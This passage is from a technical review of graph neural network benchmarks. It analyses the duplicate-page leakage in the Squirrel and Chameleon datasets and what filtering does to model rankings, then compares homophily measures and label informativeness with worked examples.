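| GloGNN | combines information from the whole graph | 61.2 → 35.1 | 3 → 14 | 70.0 → 25.9 | 3 → 17 |
| FAGCN | can add or subtract a neighbour's features | 47.6 → 41.1 | 4 → 1 | 64.2 → 41.9 | 5 → 1 |
| GBK-GNN | transforms neighbours in two ways and learns which to use | 37.1 → 35.5 | 7 → 12 | 51.4 → 39.6 | 6 → 7 |
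| JacobiConv | filters features with a learned polynomial of the graph | 46.2 → 29.7 | 5 → 17 | 68.3 → 39.0 | 4 → 10 |

FSGNN, ResNet+adj, GloGNN, FAGCN and JacobiConv are the top five models on both original datasets. On Chameleon, the fifth-placed model is almost 13 points ahead of the sixth. These large leads disappear after filtering.

The clearest evidence comes from comparing ResNet with ResNet+adj, because they differ only in whether the model uses the adjacency rows as input. The rows add 31.6 points on Squirrel and 21.6 on Chameleon in the original datasets, but only 1.8 and 1.9 in the filtered versions. Although ResNet+adj was not designed for heterophily, it beat seven of the eight heterophily-specific models on both original datasets.

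FSGNN does not take adjacency rows as input, but its neighbourhood features probably serve a similar purpose. If it averages over the pages that a page links to, copies get identical averages, each with more than 2,000 numbers. A rough calculation suggests that it classified nearly all of the copies correctly. If its accuracy on the other pages of the original Squirrel was 35.9%, the same as on the filtered version, it would need about 94% accuracy on duplicates to reach its overall score. The same calculation for Chameleon gives 102%, which is impossible, so FSGNN must also have done better on the remaining pages than its filtered score suggests. That would happen if copies in the training set also revealed the classes of the real articles.

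Luan, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Re-evaluating the Advancements of Heterophilic Graph Learning*, found similar drops with their own tuning. FSGNN fell from 72.1% to 37.6% on Squirrel and from 77.0% to 41.0% on Chameleon. LINKX, which takes adjacency rows as input, had the highest scores of any model they tested on the original Squirrel (77.4%) and Chameleon (81.4%), but scored 42.3% on filtered Chameleon. They trained on 60% of nodes in the original datasets and about half in the filtered ones, a difference too small to explain LINKX's 39-point drop.

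Their results also suggest that standard GNNs can exploit the leak in some set-ups. Their GCN scored 64.2% on the original Chameleon, 14 points higher than in Platonov and colleagues' comparison. Different splits and tuning may explain some of the gap, but a GCN that passes information in both directions could also use the copies' links. The leak may have distorted comparisons among standard GNNs too, depending on how each codebase handled edge direction.

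### What else filtering changes

Filtering removes the leak, but it also changes the task in other ways, so not every change in accuracy measures leakage.

The five classes of the original Squirrel are almost equal in size, but duplicates make up 27% of one class and 78% of another, so removing them leaves the classes unbalanced. A baseline that always picks the largest class scores 20% on the original and 34% after filtering. This probably explains why nine of the 17 models have higher accuracy on filtered Squirrel than on the original. GCN's accuracy barely changes, from 39.1% to 39.5%, but its margin over the baseline falls from 19 points to 5.5. FSGNN's margin falls from 49 points to 2. CPGNN and JacobiConv score below the baseline on filtered Squirrel, and H2GCN and GloGNN score slightly below it on filtered Chameleon.

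The original Squirrel has a second, weaker leak because duplicates are unevenly distributed across classes. A model given only whether each page is a duplicate could assign duplicates to the class with the most duplicates and all other pages to the class with the most non-duplicates. It would get 807 + 756 = 1,563 pages right, or 30%, which is 10 points more than always picking the largest class. A GNN can partly infer whether a page is a duplicate from whether it has incoming links.

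Removing the duplicates also shrinks the training sets by more than half, from about 1,090 pages to 430 on Chameleon. Platonov and colleagues took the drop in accuracy as confirmation that the models relied on leaked data, but ResNet's accuracy also fell by 12.8 points on Chameleon. ResNet does not use the graph and cannot match pages by their links, so its drop must have another cause. It may have had too few training pages, some copies may have had similar features, or the remaining pages may be harder to classify. The accuracy of GCN and GraphSAGE fell by 9.3 and 12.4 points, no more than that of ResNet, so their drops are not evidence that they matched copies by their links.

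A useful control would remove the same number of pages at random, leaving the same class sizes as in the filtered version. If a model still did well, the smaller training set could not explain its drop on the filtered data. GraphSAGE's scores partly serve this purpose, since the same trained model did far better on duplicates than on other pages. But the two groups have different mixes of classes, so the comparison is not exact.

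### Which conclusions survive

The main criticism holds up well. The datasets contain many duplicated pages, which reveal test labels, and some models' gains of more than 25 points disappeared when the duplicates were removed. The other effects of filtering can't plausibly explain this, because ResNet and ResNet+adj faced the same change in class balance and training size. High scores on the original datasets are therefore not evidence that a model handles heterophily well.

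The new rankings are much weaker evidence. Filtered Chameleon has about 178 test pages per split, so at 40% accuracy the standard error for one split is 3.7 points. Even if two models were compared on all 890 pages, and exactly one of them was right on 30% of those pages, the standard error of the difference in their accuracy would be about 1.8 points, and a gap of less than about 3.7 points could easily be chance. Twelve of the 17 models are within 3.2 points of one another.

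Filtered Squirrel is larger, with 2,223 pages, but the models' scores are closer together. The same calculation gives a threshold of about 2.3 points, and the models ranked 6th to 15th span only 1.6. FSGNN's fall from first place is real, but its exact rank of 10th means little. FAGCN ranks first on both filtered datasets, by 1.6 points on Squirrel and 0.9 on Chameleon, but neither lead is large enough to show that it is the best model. Still, because a heterophily-specific model ranks first, the filtered datasets do not show that standard GNNs are better. Platonov and colleagues' evidence for that claim comes mainly from their replacement datasets.

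Luan and colleagues' results give a direct check on the new rankings, since they tested several of the same models on the filtered versions.

| Model | Filtered Squirrel, Platonov and colleagues | Filtered Squirrel, Luan and colleagues | Filtered Chameleon, Platonov and colleagues | Filtered Chameleon, Luan and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FSGNN | 35.9 | 37.6 | 40.6 | 41.0 |
| GBK-GNN | 35.5 | 35.1 | 39.6 | 36.2 |
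| H2GCN | 35.1 | 42.8 | 26.8 | 42.9 |
| JacobiConv | 29.7 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 41.4 |

The two papers report closely matching results for FSGNN, so its collapse does not depend on one group's code. Their results differ by 16 points for H2GCN on Chameleon and by 13 for JacobiConv on Squirrel. JacobiConv came last of 17 on filtered Squirrel in the first paper, but its score in the second would have put it first among those 17.

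Tuning is a plausible reason. Platonov and colleagues tuned the learning rate and weight decay of each heterophily-specific model, but for all except GloGNN they kept the model-specific settings that its creators had chosen for Squirrel. If those settings were chosen on the original Squirrel, they may have helped the models recognise copies but worked poorly on the filtered data. The filtered scores could then be lower than some specialised models can achieve.

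It is also somewhat unclear which data the criticism covers. Platonov and colleagues studied the links in the SNAP version of the raw data. The version on the creators' website has the same repeated traffic values but different edges, so the findings about the duplicates' links do not carry over to it. Matching duplicates by their links works only if pages with the same traffic also have the same neighbours, which anyone using that version would need to check.

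### How papers in 2026 use these datasets

More than three years after the duplicates became public, researchers still vary widely in how they handle the two datasets. Four papers from 2026 show the range of approaches, but not how common each one is.

*Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* uses the original versions of Squirrel and Chameleon and warns that the duplicates can leak information. Its method, GLARE, changes a graph's edges and learns new node features, then passes both to an ordinary classifier. GLARE improves accuracy by an average of 5.8 points across five classifiers and six datasets. The table shows accuracy on each dataset, averaged over the five classifiers.

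| Dataset | Original graph (%) | With GLARE (%) | Change (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Squirrel (original version) | 33.4 | 50.7 | +17.3 |
| Chameleon (original version) | 46.3 | 64.3 | +18.0 |
| Actor | 31.5 | 35.1 | +3.6 |
| Tolokers | 78.8 | 79.5 | +0.7 |
| Amazon-ratings | 48.4 | 48.2 | −0.2 |
| Roman-empire | 70.1 | 65.7 | −4.4 |

The average change on the last four datasets is about zero, so the overall gain comes entirely from the two with duplicates. The paper attributes the large gains on Squirrel and Chameleon to their weak features, which leave more room for a learned graph to help. Leakage is at least as plausible an explanation. One of GLARE's steps selects candidate pairs of nodes to connect by comparing averages over their neighbourhoods, leaving out each node's own features. Two pages with identical links have identical averages and therefore the highest possible similarity,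 so they are likely to be among the candidates. An edge between two copies lets a classifier pass information from a labelled page to its unlabelled duplicate.

A variant of GLARE that uses no labels when changing the graph still reaches 50.5% on Squirrel and 63.7% on Chameleon. This fits the leakage explanation, because finding duplicated pages does not require labels. Running GLARE on the filtered versions would be a simple test of that explanation.

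*Efficient Dynamic Algorithms for Graph Neural Networks with Non-Linear Propagation* (Banihashem, JafariRaviz et al., 2026) reports results on both the original and filtered versions of the datasets. The paper introduces a fast way to update node representations when a graph's edges change, and compares its model's accuracy with that of six existing models on the same splits. On the original datasets, GREAD was the best model, with 58.2% on Squirrel and 70.5% on Chameleon, while the best versions of the paper's own model scored 41.8% and 56.2%. On both filtered datasets, the paper's model beat all six, including GREAD. The main results table covers the original datasets and the filtered results are in an appendix, so a reader who saw only the main table would conclude that GREAD was better by 14 to 16 points.

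Jahn, Waldmann and colleagues (2026), in *SpecValley*, use only the filtered versions, citing the leakage. Their model beats the best earlier result by 2.4 points on Squirrel and 1.3 on Chameleon, but they note that both margins are within the confidence intervals. They took the earlier models' scores from other papers and ran their own model on newly drawn splits, which makes such small differences even harder to interpret.

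Jahn and colleagues did not filter Crocodile, a third Wikipedia graph from the same collection. They made it a classification task by dividing its articles into five equal classes by traffic. Their model scored 77.2% on Crocodile, compared with 43.8% on filtered Chameleon. The higher score does not necessarily indicate leakage, since a version of the model without any graph information reached 68.4% on Crocodile. Platonov and colleagues reported duplicates only for Squirrel and Chameleon, but Crocodile shares their source, so it would be worth checking for duplicates too.

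Finkelshtein, Linhares and colleagues (2026), in *The Universal Classifier for Graph Learning*, leave out Squirrel and Chameleon. They trained a single model to work on graphs with different features and classes, and tested its node classification on nine other datasets, including two of Platonov and colleagues' replacements. They cite Platonov and colleagues' work on benchmark quality as a guide to choosing datasets, but do not mention the duplicates.

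## Edge homophily and its corrections

Researchers decide which graphs are heterophilic by computing a homophily measure, but the popular measures often disagree. *Revisiting Graph Homophily Measures* (Mironov and Prokhorenkova, 2024) compared how different measures rank every pair of graphs from 21 node classification datasets. Edge homophily and adjusted homophily disagreed about which graph was more homophilic in 19% of the pairs. In a collection of small molecule graphs, which resemble one another more, they disagreed in 27%.

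### Four measures on one graph

Suppose a graph has $n$ nodes, a set of edges $E$ and $m$ classes. Node $v$ has class $y_v$, neighbours $N(v)$ and $d(v)$ links. If $E_{same}$ contains the edges whose two ends share a class, edge homophily is simply

$$h_{edge} = \frac{|E_{same}|}{|E|}.$$

Node homophily, which Pei and colleagues used, takes the same fraction among each node's own neighbours and then averages over nodes. A node with two links therefore counts as much as one with two hundred:

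$$h_{node} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{v}\frac{|\{u\in N(v): y_u=y_v\}|}{d(v)}.$$

Lim and colleagues introduced class homophily to correct for class sizes. Let $n_k$ be the number of nodes in class $k$, $D_k$ the sum of those nodes' link counts, and $s_k$ the share of those links that lead to class $k$ itself. Then

$$h_{class} = \frac{1}{m-1}\sum_{k}\left[s_k-\frac{n_k}{n}\right]_+,$$

where $[x]_+$ means $x$ if it is positive and zero otherwise.

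Adjusted homophily also corrects for chance, but it weights classes by their links instead of their nodes. Every edge has two ends, and class $k$ owns a share $\bar p_k = D_k/(2|E|)$ of them. The measure is

$$h_{adj} = \frac{h_{edge}-\sum_k \bar p_k^2}{1-\sum_k \bar p_k^2}.$$

An example graph has three biology papers (A, B and C) and two physics papers (D and E). Its five edges link A to each of the other papers and B to C.

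| Measure | Calculation | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Edge homophily | 3 of 5 edges stay within a field | 0.60 |
| Node homophily | (0.5 + 1 + 1 + 0 + 0) / 5 | 0.50 |
| Class homophily | (6/8 − 3/5) for biology, 0 for physics | 0.15 |
| Adjusted homophily | (0.60 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) | −0.25 |

The first measure suggests that papers mostly link within their field, but the last suggests that they do so less often than expected by chance. The physics papers link only to biology, so their term in class homophily is 0 − 2/5, and the formula replaces this negative value with zero.

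### Random pairing of edge ends

The 0.68 in the last row comes from imagining that every edge is cut in half and the loose ends are joined in random pairs. This procedure, called the configuration model, preserves each node's number of links but removes any relation between links and classes.

An end that belongs to class $k$ then meets another end of class $k$ with probability $(D_k-1)/(2|E|-1)$, which is close to $\bar p_k$ in a large graph. The probability that an edge has both ends in class $k$ is therefore about $\bar p_k^2$, and the expected share of same-class edges is

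$$S=\sum_k \bar p_k^2.$$

In the example, biology owns 8 of the 10 ends, so $S = 0.8^2+0.2^2 = 0.68$. (The exact expectation is 0.64, but the difference disappears once a graph has thousands of edges.)

*Characterizing Graph Datasets for Node Classification* (Platonov, Babenko and colleagues, 2022) derives adjusted homophily from edge homophily in two steps. It first subtracts $S$, so that a randomly paired graph scores about 0. It then divides by $1-S$, so that a graph with only same-class edges scores exactly 1.

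Newman introduced the formula in *Mixing patterns in networks* in 2003, before graph neural networks existed, and called it the assortativity coefficient. In one of his examples, from a San Francisco study, both partners belonged to the same racial or ethnic group in about 74% of heterosexual couples, compared with 31% under random pairing, so the coefficient is 0.62. With two classes, the coefficient is the correlation between the labels at the two ends of an edge.

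### How class sizes inflate edge homophily

Edge homophily can be high even when links are unrelated to class. Minesweeper, one of the replacement datasets that Platonov and colleagues proposed in 2023, shows this most clearly. Its nodes are the cells of a grid, classed as "mine" or "not a mine", and a random 20% of them are mines. Neighbouring cells are therefore no more likely to share a class than two cells picked at random, yet edge homophily is 0.68, the value expected by chance from the class sizes ($0.8^2+0.2^2$).

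Adjusted homophily is 0.0094. If the 39,402 edges were placed at random, its standard deviation would be about $1/\sqrt{39402}$, or 0.005, so 0.0094 is within two standard deviations of zero.

Edge homophily can also rank two graphs in the wrong order. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compare a random graph, in which one class holds 90% of the nodes and the other 10%, with a graph of two equal classes. In the second graph, same-class pairs are 1.5 times as likely to be linked as mixed pairs. Edge homophily is 0.82 for the first graph and 0.60 for the second, even though only the second has any homophily. Adjusted homophily is 0 for the first and 0.2 for the second.

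Questions, another of the replacement datasets, is a less obvious case. Its nodes are users of a question-answering site, and the classes separate the 97% who stayed active from those whose accounts were deleted or blocked. Edge homophily is 0.8396 and adjusted homophily 0.0207. Rearranging the formula recovers the chance value:

$$S=\frac{h_{edge}-h_{adj}}{1-h_{adj}}=\frac{0.8396-0.0207}{1-0.0207}\approx 0.836.$$

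With two classes, $S=p^2+(1-p)^2$, where $p$ is the larger class's share of edge ends. Solving for $p$ gives

$$p=\frac{1+\sqrt{2S-1}}{2}\approx 0.91.$$

Active users account for 97% of the nodes but only about 91% of the edge ends. Removed users account for the rest, with roughly 19 links each, against 6 per active user. About 11% of removed users' links go to other removed users, compared with the 9% expected from random pairing.

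If the correction used node counts instead, the expected share of same-class edges would be $0.97^2+0.03^2$, or 0.94, and the observed 0.84 would look like a large shortfall. Putting 0.94 into the adjusted formula gives about −1.8, although the properly weighted measure cannot go below −1. The shortfall appears because removed users have many links, not because they avoid one another.

### Five requirements for a homophily measure

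Platonov and colleagues proposed five properties that a homophily measure should have for its values to be comparable across datasets, and worked out which measures have them.

| Property | What it requires | Edge | Node | Class | Adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximal agreement | All graphs with only same-class edges get the same top value, and no other graph gets it | yes | yes | yes | yes |
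| Minimal agreement | All graphs with only cross-class edges get the same bottom value, and no other graph gets it | yes | yes | no | no |
| Constant baseline | When links are unrelated to classes, the value is close to one fixed number, whatever the class sizes | no | no | no | yes |
| Empty class tolerance | Adding a label that no node has changes nothing | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Monotonicity | Adding a same-class edge raises the value, and adding a cross-class edge lowers it | yes | no | no | only above a threshold |

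Node homophily fails monotonicity because adding an edge between two nodes of the same class does not change its value if all their neighbours already share that class. Class homophily fails empty class tolerance because an unused label has no links, so its term becomes zero divided by zero.

Edge homophily has four of the five properties in the table, while adjusted homophily has three and part of a fourth, so the table does not quite support the claim by Platonov and colleagues that adjusted homophily "dominates" the alternatives. Their recommendation depends on treating the constant baseline as the most important property, which is reasonable for comparing datasets. Without a constant baseline, two graphs with no homophily can score 0.50 and 0.96 only because one has equal classes and the other has a 98:2 split.

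Class homophily was meant to provide such a baseline, but Platonov and colleagues give a non-homophilic graph on which it fails. The graph has $r$ red nodes, all linked to one another. Each red node is also linked to $r-1$ blue nodes, which have no other links. Half of each red node's neighbours are therefore red, and each blue node's only neighbour is red.

There are $r$ red nodes among $r^2$ nodes in total, so the red term is $1/2-1/r$. The blue term is $0-(1-1/r)$, which the formula replaces with zero. Class homophily is therefore

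$$h_{class}=\frac12-\frac1r,$$

which is 0.25 for $r=4$ and approaches 0.5 as the graph grows. Adjusted homophily is −0.5 for every $r$, because one third of the edges join nodes of the same colour, compared with five ninths under random pairing.

Discarding the negative term causes the whole discrepancy here. If the blue term were kept, the sum would also be −0.5. With negative terms kept, class and adjusted homophily would be equal on any graph with two classes, because the node shares add up to one and cancel out of the sum. The two measures are therefore equal on Minesweeper, where neither term is negative. On Questions, the formula discards a negative term for active users, so class homophily is 0.079 instead of 0.021.

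### The weak points of adjusted homophily

If no edge joins nodes of the same class, adjusted homophily equals $-S/(1-S)$, which depends on the number of classes and how the edge endpoints are distributed among them. It has a value of −0.50 for a triangle whose three nodes are in different classes, and −0.33 for four fully connected nodes in four different classes.

This makes small negative values hard to interpret. Roman-empire, a replacement dataset with 18 classes, has an adjusted homophily of −0.047, which is close to the neutral value of zero even though its nodes link to their own class only about half as often as they would at random. Its chance value is only 0.090, so its adjusted homophily cannot fall below −0.098.

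Newman had defended the varying minimum. When there are many classes, random links mostly join different ones, so a graph with only cross-class edges is close to a random graph, and its value should be close to zero. Mironov and Prokhorenkova argue that fully heterophilic graphs should all get the same value. Both positions are sensible because Newman's scale measures how many more or fewer same-class edges a graph has than expected, while a scale with a fixed minimum measures how close the graph is to having none.

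The other weakness of adjusted homophily is that it is not always monotonic. Platonov and colleagues prove that it is monotonic above $S/(1+S)$, a threshold that is always below 0.5, but that monotonicity can fail at lower values. All five of their replacement datasets have adjusted homophily below their respective thresholds. On Questions, for example, the value is 0.02 and the threshold is 0.46.

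The failures require more than two classes, however, so they do not affect Minesweeper, Questions or Tolokers, a graph of crowdsourcing workers labelled as banned or not banned. In a four-class example from Mironov and Prokhorenkova, one edge joins class 1 to class 2, eight join class 3 to class 4, and classes 3 and 4 have one internal edge each. Removing the edge between classes 1 and 2 should raise homophily, but adjusted homophily falls from −0.40 to −0.60. With only two classes left, random pairing would produce a larger share of same-class edges, so the observed share falls further below the expected one.

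Roman-empire has the same problem. The derivative shows that adding an edge between two of its classes raises adjusted homophily if those classes together account for less than about 13% of edge endpoints. The average pair among its 18 classes accounts for 11%, so some pairs must fall below that threshold. One edge among 32,927 barely changes the value, but because such edges can raise it, small differences between strongly heterophilic graphs are not meaningful.

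### Unbiased homophily and other proposals

Platonov and colleagues left open whether any measure could have all five properties. Mironov and Prokhorenkova constructed one, which they call unbiased homophily. Let $c_{ii}$ be the fraction of edges inside class $i$, and $c_{ij}$ half the fraction between classes $i$ and $j$. Adding up $\sqrt{c_{ii}c_{jj}}$ over all pairs of different classes gives a total $P$, and adding up $c_{ij}$ over the same pairs gives a total $Q$. The measure is

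$$h_{unb}=\frac{P-Q}{P+Q}.$$

Under random pairing, $c_{ii}=\bar p_i^2$ and $c_{ij}=\bar p_i\bar p_j$, so $P$ equals $Q$ and the value is zero. The value is 1 if all edges stay within classes and −1 if none do. The value on Roman-empire is −0.49, which matches the calculation that same-class links are about half as common as expected by chance.

The simple formula has an exception. If only one class has internal edges, every product $c_{ii}c_{jj}$ is zero and the value is −1, however many internal edges that class has. This happens in the five-paper example, where three of the five edges join biology papers, and in the graph of red and blue nodes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova also give a version with an extra term,

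$$\alpha\min\left(\sum_i\sqrt{c_{ii}},\,1\right),\qquad \alpha>0,$$

which has all the properties without exception. They still recommend leaving the term out, because the exception is rare in real data and the extra term makes the value depend on an arbitrary choice of $\alpha$.

One of their arguments against adjusted homophily is less convincing. They compare two six-node graphs in which every pair of nodes shares an edge. One graph has six classes of one node each, and the other has three classes of two. Adjusted homophily is −0.2 for both, which they consider a fault because only the second graph has same-class edges. But when every possible edge exists, the edges show no preference for any class, so giving both graphs the same value is defensible.

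Karimi and Oliveira (2023), in *On the inadequacy of nominal assortativity for assessing homophily in networks*, argue that the same formula misrepresents networks whose groups differ in size or in how they mix, and propose a version that adjusts for group sizes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova reply that dividing each $c_{ij}$ by the two classes' shares of the nodes destroys both maximal agreement and the constant baseline. However, their proof uses divided values that no longer add up to one. Rescaling them to add up to one restores both properties, though minimal agreement still fails. The rescaled version gives about 0.04 on the Questions dataset, so the choice between these corrections does not change the conclusion for that dataset.

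Mironov and Prokhorenkova prove that no measure can meet all their requirements for directed graphs. Suppose some classes have only outgoing edges and the others have only incoming ones. Every edge then joins different classes, so minimal agreement requires the lowest value. But randomly pairing outgoing with incoming ends would produce the same pattern, so the constant baseline requires the neutral value. Their comparison, like that of Platonov and colleagues, first converts every graph to an undirected one.

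Even plain edge homophily can differ between papers for the same graph. Lim and colleagues and Luan and colleagues both report 0.07 for snap-patents, a graph of patent citations. Platonov and colleagues use almost the same number of edges but compute an edge homophily of 0.22 and an adjusted homophily of 0.00. The reason for the gap is unclear, but the graph would be strongly heterophilic at 0.07 and about neutral at 0.22.

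Adjusted homophily is now common but has not replaced the older measures. *Homophily in Complex Networks* (2025), a survey, lists more than a dozen ways to measure homophily, including the unbiased version. *Learning the Graph and the Embedding Together* reports five measures because they can give conflicting results. *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning* (2026) still defines homophily by the edge ratio alone and treats values near 1 as strong homophily, so Questions would count as strongly homophilic.

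### Are Minesweeper, Tolokers and Questions heterophilic?

Whether a dataset counts as heterophilic can depend on the measure. Luan and colleagues call a dataset heterophilic if its edge or node homophily is below or close to 0.5, and homophilic otherwise. By this rule, three of the five datasets in Platonov and colleagues' heterophilic benchmark (Minesweeper, Tolokers and Questions) are homophilic, and Luan and colleagues conclude that researchers should not use them to test GNNs on heterophily. Platonov and colleagues had included the three because their adjusted homophily is close to zero.

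The table compares the five datasets using values from Mironov and Prokhorenkova. The chance values follow from edge and adjusted homophily, as for Questions.

| Dataset | Edge homophily | Chance value | Adjusted | Unbiased | Luan and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Roman-empire | 0.05 | 0.09 | −0.05 | −0.49 | heterophilic |
| Amazon-ratings | 0.38 | 0.28 | 0.14 | 0.28 | heterophilic |
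| Minesweeper | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.01 | 0.01 | homophilic |
| Tolokers | 0.59 | 0.55 | 0.09 | 0.10 | homophilic |
| Questions | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.02 | 0.06 | homophilic |

The 0.5 rule, which calls a graph homophilic if more than half of its edges join nodes of the same class, works badly on these benchmarks. Amazon-ratings, a graph of products that people buy together, has more same-class edges relative to chance than any of the other graphs, but the rule labels it heterophilic because it has five classes instead of two. Minesweeper is labeled homophilic even though its classes are assigned at random. Any graph with two random classes would get the same label if one class were large enough.

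The rule also puts similar graphs in different categories. Tolokers and twitch-gamers, a social network from Lim and colleagues' collection, both have an adjusted homophily of 0.09. Luan and colleagues call Tolokers homophilic and twitch-gamers heterophilic because their edge homophily is 0.59 and 0.55, respectively. In the same table, Genius, another network from Lim and colleagues' collection, has a higher edge homophily than Tolokers, at 0.62, but is classified as heterophilic because its node homophily is listed as 0.10. Mironov and Prokhorenkova compute a node homophily of 0.51 for Genius after making the graph undirected.

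Platonov and colleagues' label is better supported, but whether it fits depends on what "heterophilic" means. Minesweeper and Questions clearly qualify if it means the absence of homophily, but only Roman-empire, of the five datasets, qualifies if it means that nodes tend to link to other classes. Mironov and Prokhorenkova call random graphs neutral, which is the most accurate word for Minesweeper and a good one for Questions.

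Tolokers is slightly homophilic. Banned workers account for about 34% of edge ends, but about 40% of their links go to other banned workers. The correlation between the labels at the two ends of an edge is weak, at 0.09, but with 519,000 edges it is far larger than the sampling error would be if the edges were independent. Amazon-ratings is more homophilic, so a benchmark that includes Amazon-ratings has no good reason to exclude Tolokers as too homophilic.

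Luan and colleagues' reading has a better argument behind it than the 0.5 threshold. Researchers originally worried about heterophily because averaging mixes nodes of different classes, and the amount of mixing depends on the raw share of cross-class edges, not on how that share compares with chance. In Questions, only 16% of edges join different classes, so averaging mostly combines active users with other active users.

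That argument holds for the majority class but not for the minority class, which models are meant to identify and whose nodes link mostly to the other class. *Unifying Graph Neural Networks Through a Common Layer Equation* (2026) warns that one figure for a whole graph can hide a mix of homophilic and heterophilic neighbourhoods, as happens in all three disputed datasets. About 89% of removed users' links in Questions go to active users, about 80% of a mine's neighbours are safe cells, and about 60% of banned workers' links in Tolokers go to workers who were not banned.

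## Label informativeness

Homophily measures count the links within each class but don't capture where the other links go. Suppose a graph has four classes of equal size (red, blue, green and yellow) and no link joins two nodes of the same class. In a paired version, red nodes link only to blue nodes and green nodes only to yellow. In a mixed version, each class's links are split evenly among the other three.

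Both versions have an edge homophily of 0, an adjusted homophily (which corrects for chance) of −1/3, and an unbiased homophily of −1. But predicting a node's class from one neighbour's class is much easier in the paired version, where a node with a red neighbour must be blue. In the mixed version, a red neighbour shows only that the node is not red. Platonov and colleagues proposed label informativeness (LI) to distinguish such graphs.

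### Entropy and mutual information

LI builds on entropy, a measure of uncertainty. If a node belongs to class $c$ with probability $p(c)$, the entropy of its class $y$ is

$$H(y)=-\sum_c p(c)\log_2 p(c).$$

Entropy is measured in bits and is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to find the class. Two equally likely classes have an entropy of 1 bit, and four have 2 bits. If one of two classes has a probability of 97%, the entropy is only 0.19 bits, because guessing that class is nearly always right.

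Learning a neighbour's class $y'$ changes these probabilities. The conditional entropy $H(y|y')$ is the average uncertainty that remains, and the mutual information is the reduction:

$$I(y,y')=H(y)-H(y|y').$$

In the paired graph, knowing a neighbour's class removes all 2 bits of uncertainty about a node's class. In the mixed graph, three equally likely classes remain, with an entropy of $\log_2 3$, or 1.58 bits, so the mutual information is 0.42 bits.

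LI is the share of the original uncertainty that the neighbour's class removes,

$$\mathrm{LI}=\frac{I(y,y')}{H(y)},$$

where $y$ and $y'$ are the classes at the two ends of a random edge. It is 1 for the paired graph and 0.21 for the mixed one. In general, LI is 0 when the two classes are independent and 1 when the neighbour's class always determines the node's class.

A graph with only same-class links also has an LI of 1, since a neighbour's class determines the node's class. LI therefore does not measure whether a graph is homophilic, and Platonov and colleagues recommend reporting it together with adjusted homophily.

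### Calculating LI from the edges

To calculate LI, count every edge once in each direction. Let $p(c,c')$ be the share of these ordered pairs that run from class $c$ to class $c'$, and let $\bar p(c)$ be the share of edge ends that belong to class $c$. Mutual information compares each pair's frequency with the frequency expected if the two ends were independent:

$$I(y,y')=\sum_{c,c'}p(c,c')\log\frac{p(c,c')}{\bar p(c)\,\bar p(c')}.$$

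The logarithm of the fraction splits into three terms. Adding $p(c,c')$ over all values of $c'$ gives $\bar p(c)$, so the two terms from the denominator each add up to $H(y)$. The mutual information is therefore $2H(y)$ minus the entropy of the pair of classes. Dividing by $H(y)$ gives the form that is easiest to compute:

$$\mathrm{LI}=2-\frac{\sum_{c,c'}p(c,c')\log p(c,c')}{\sum_c \bar p(c)\log\bar p(c)}.$$

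The base of the logarithm cancels out. Pairs of classes with no edges between them contribute zero.

The earlier five-paper graph, in which biology paper A links to the four other papers and B links to C, gives these frequencies:

| | Neighbour in biology | Neighbour in physics | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paper in biology | 0.6 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Paper in physics | 0.2 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

The entropy of the totals is 0.722 bits and the entropy of the four inner cells is 1.371 bits, so LI is 2 − 1.371/0.722, or 0.10. If a paper has a physics neighbour, it must be in biology. But four neighbours in five are in biology, and a biology neighbour only lowers the probability that the paper is in biology from 80% to 75%.

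The formula in Luan and colleagues' main text mixes the two forms. It keeps the "2 −" of the short form but puts the long form's fraction inside the logarithm, so it equals 2 + LI, which ranges from 2 to 3. This is probably a misprint, because they state that LI lies between 0 and 1, and their appendix has the correct formula. *The Heterophilic Graph Learning Handbook* (2024) prints both correct forms side by side.

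### Random edges and random nodes

Choosing a random edge gives more weight to nodes with many neighbours. Platonov and colleagues also define a node-sampled variant, which chooses a random node and then one of its neighbours at random. This gives every node equal weight, as in node homophily.

They expect the edge-sampled value to be lower in many graphs, because a node with many links is likely to have more varied neighbours. On most real datasets the two values are close. The largest gaps are on Twitter-hate, a graph of Twitter users labelled by whether they post hateful messages (0.23 for edges and 0.51 for nodes), and on the social network Genius (0.00 and 0.17).

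However, Platonov and colleagues' printed formula for the node-sampled variant contains an error. It assumes that the neighbour's class follows the classes' shares of edge ends, which is true when edges are sampled at random but not when nodes are. In a graph where one red node is linked to nine blue nodes and there are no other links, the red node has half of the edge ends but is the chosen neighbour nine times out of ten. The neighbour's class determines the node's class, so LI should be 1, but the printed formula gives 2.1.

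The error can only make the value too high. If the published figures come from this formula, they may overstate node-sampled LI on graphs where a few nodes have most of the links, and the 0.17 for Genius may be partly or wholly an artefact. The edge-sampled version, which researchers usually mean by LI, does not have this problem.

### A model that varies homophily and LI separately

Platonov and colleagues used a stochastic block model, a random graph in which the probability of a link depends only on the classes of the two nodes. It has four equal classes, arranged in two pairs of partners. A share $p_0$ of a node's links go to its own class, $p_1$ to the partner class, and $p_2$ to each of the other two, so $p_0+p_1+2p_2=1$. In a large graph,

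$$h_{adj}=\frac{4}{3}p_0-\frac13,\qquad \mathrm{LI}=1-\frac{H(p_0,p_1,p_2,p_2)}{\log 4}.$$

Adjusted homophily depends only on $p_0$, while LI also depends on how the remaining links divide among the other classes.

| Where each class's links go | $p_0$ | $p_1$ | $p_2$ | Adjusted homophily | LI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own class only | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Partner class only | 0 | 1 | 0 | −0.33 | 1 |
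| The two non-partner classes | 0 | 0 | 1/2 | −0.33 | 0.50 |
| The three other classes evenly | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | −0.33 | 0.21 |
| A quarter to own class, the rest to partner | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 | 0 | 0.59 |
| All four classes evenly | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 0 |

With four equal classes and no same-class links, adjusted homophily is always −1/3, but label informativeness (LI) can be anywhere from 0.21 to 1. It can't be lower because a neighbor's label always rules out one class. Ruling out one class is less informative when there are more classes. If nodes link evenly to every class but their own, LI is $1-\log(C-1)/\log C$ for $C$ equal classes, which is 0.14 for five classes and 0.02 for 18.

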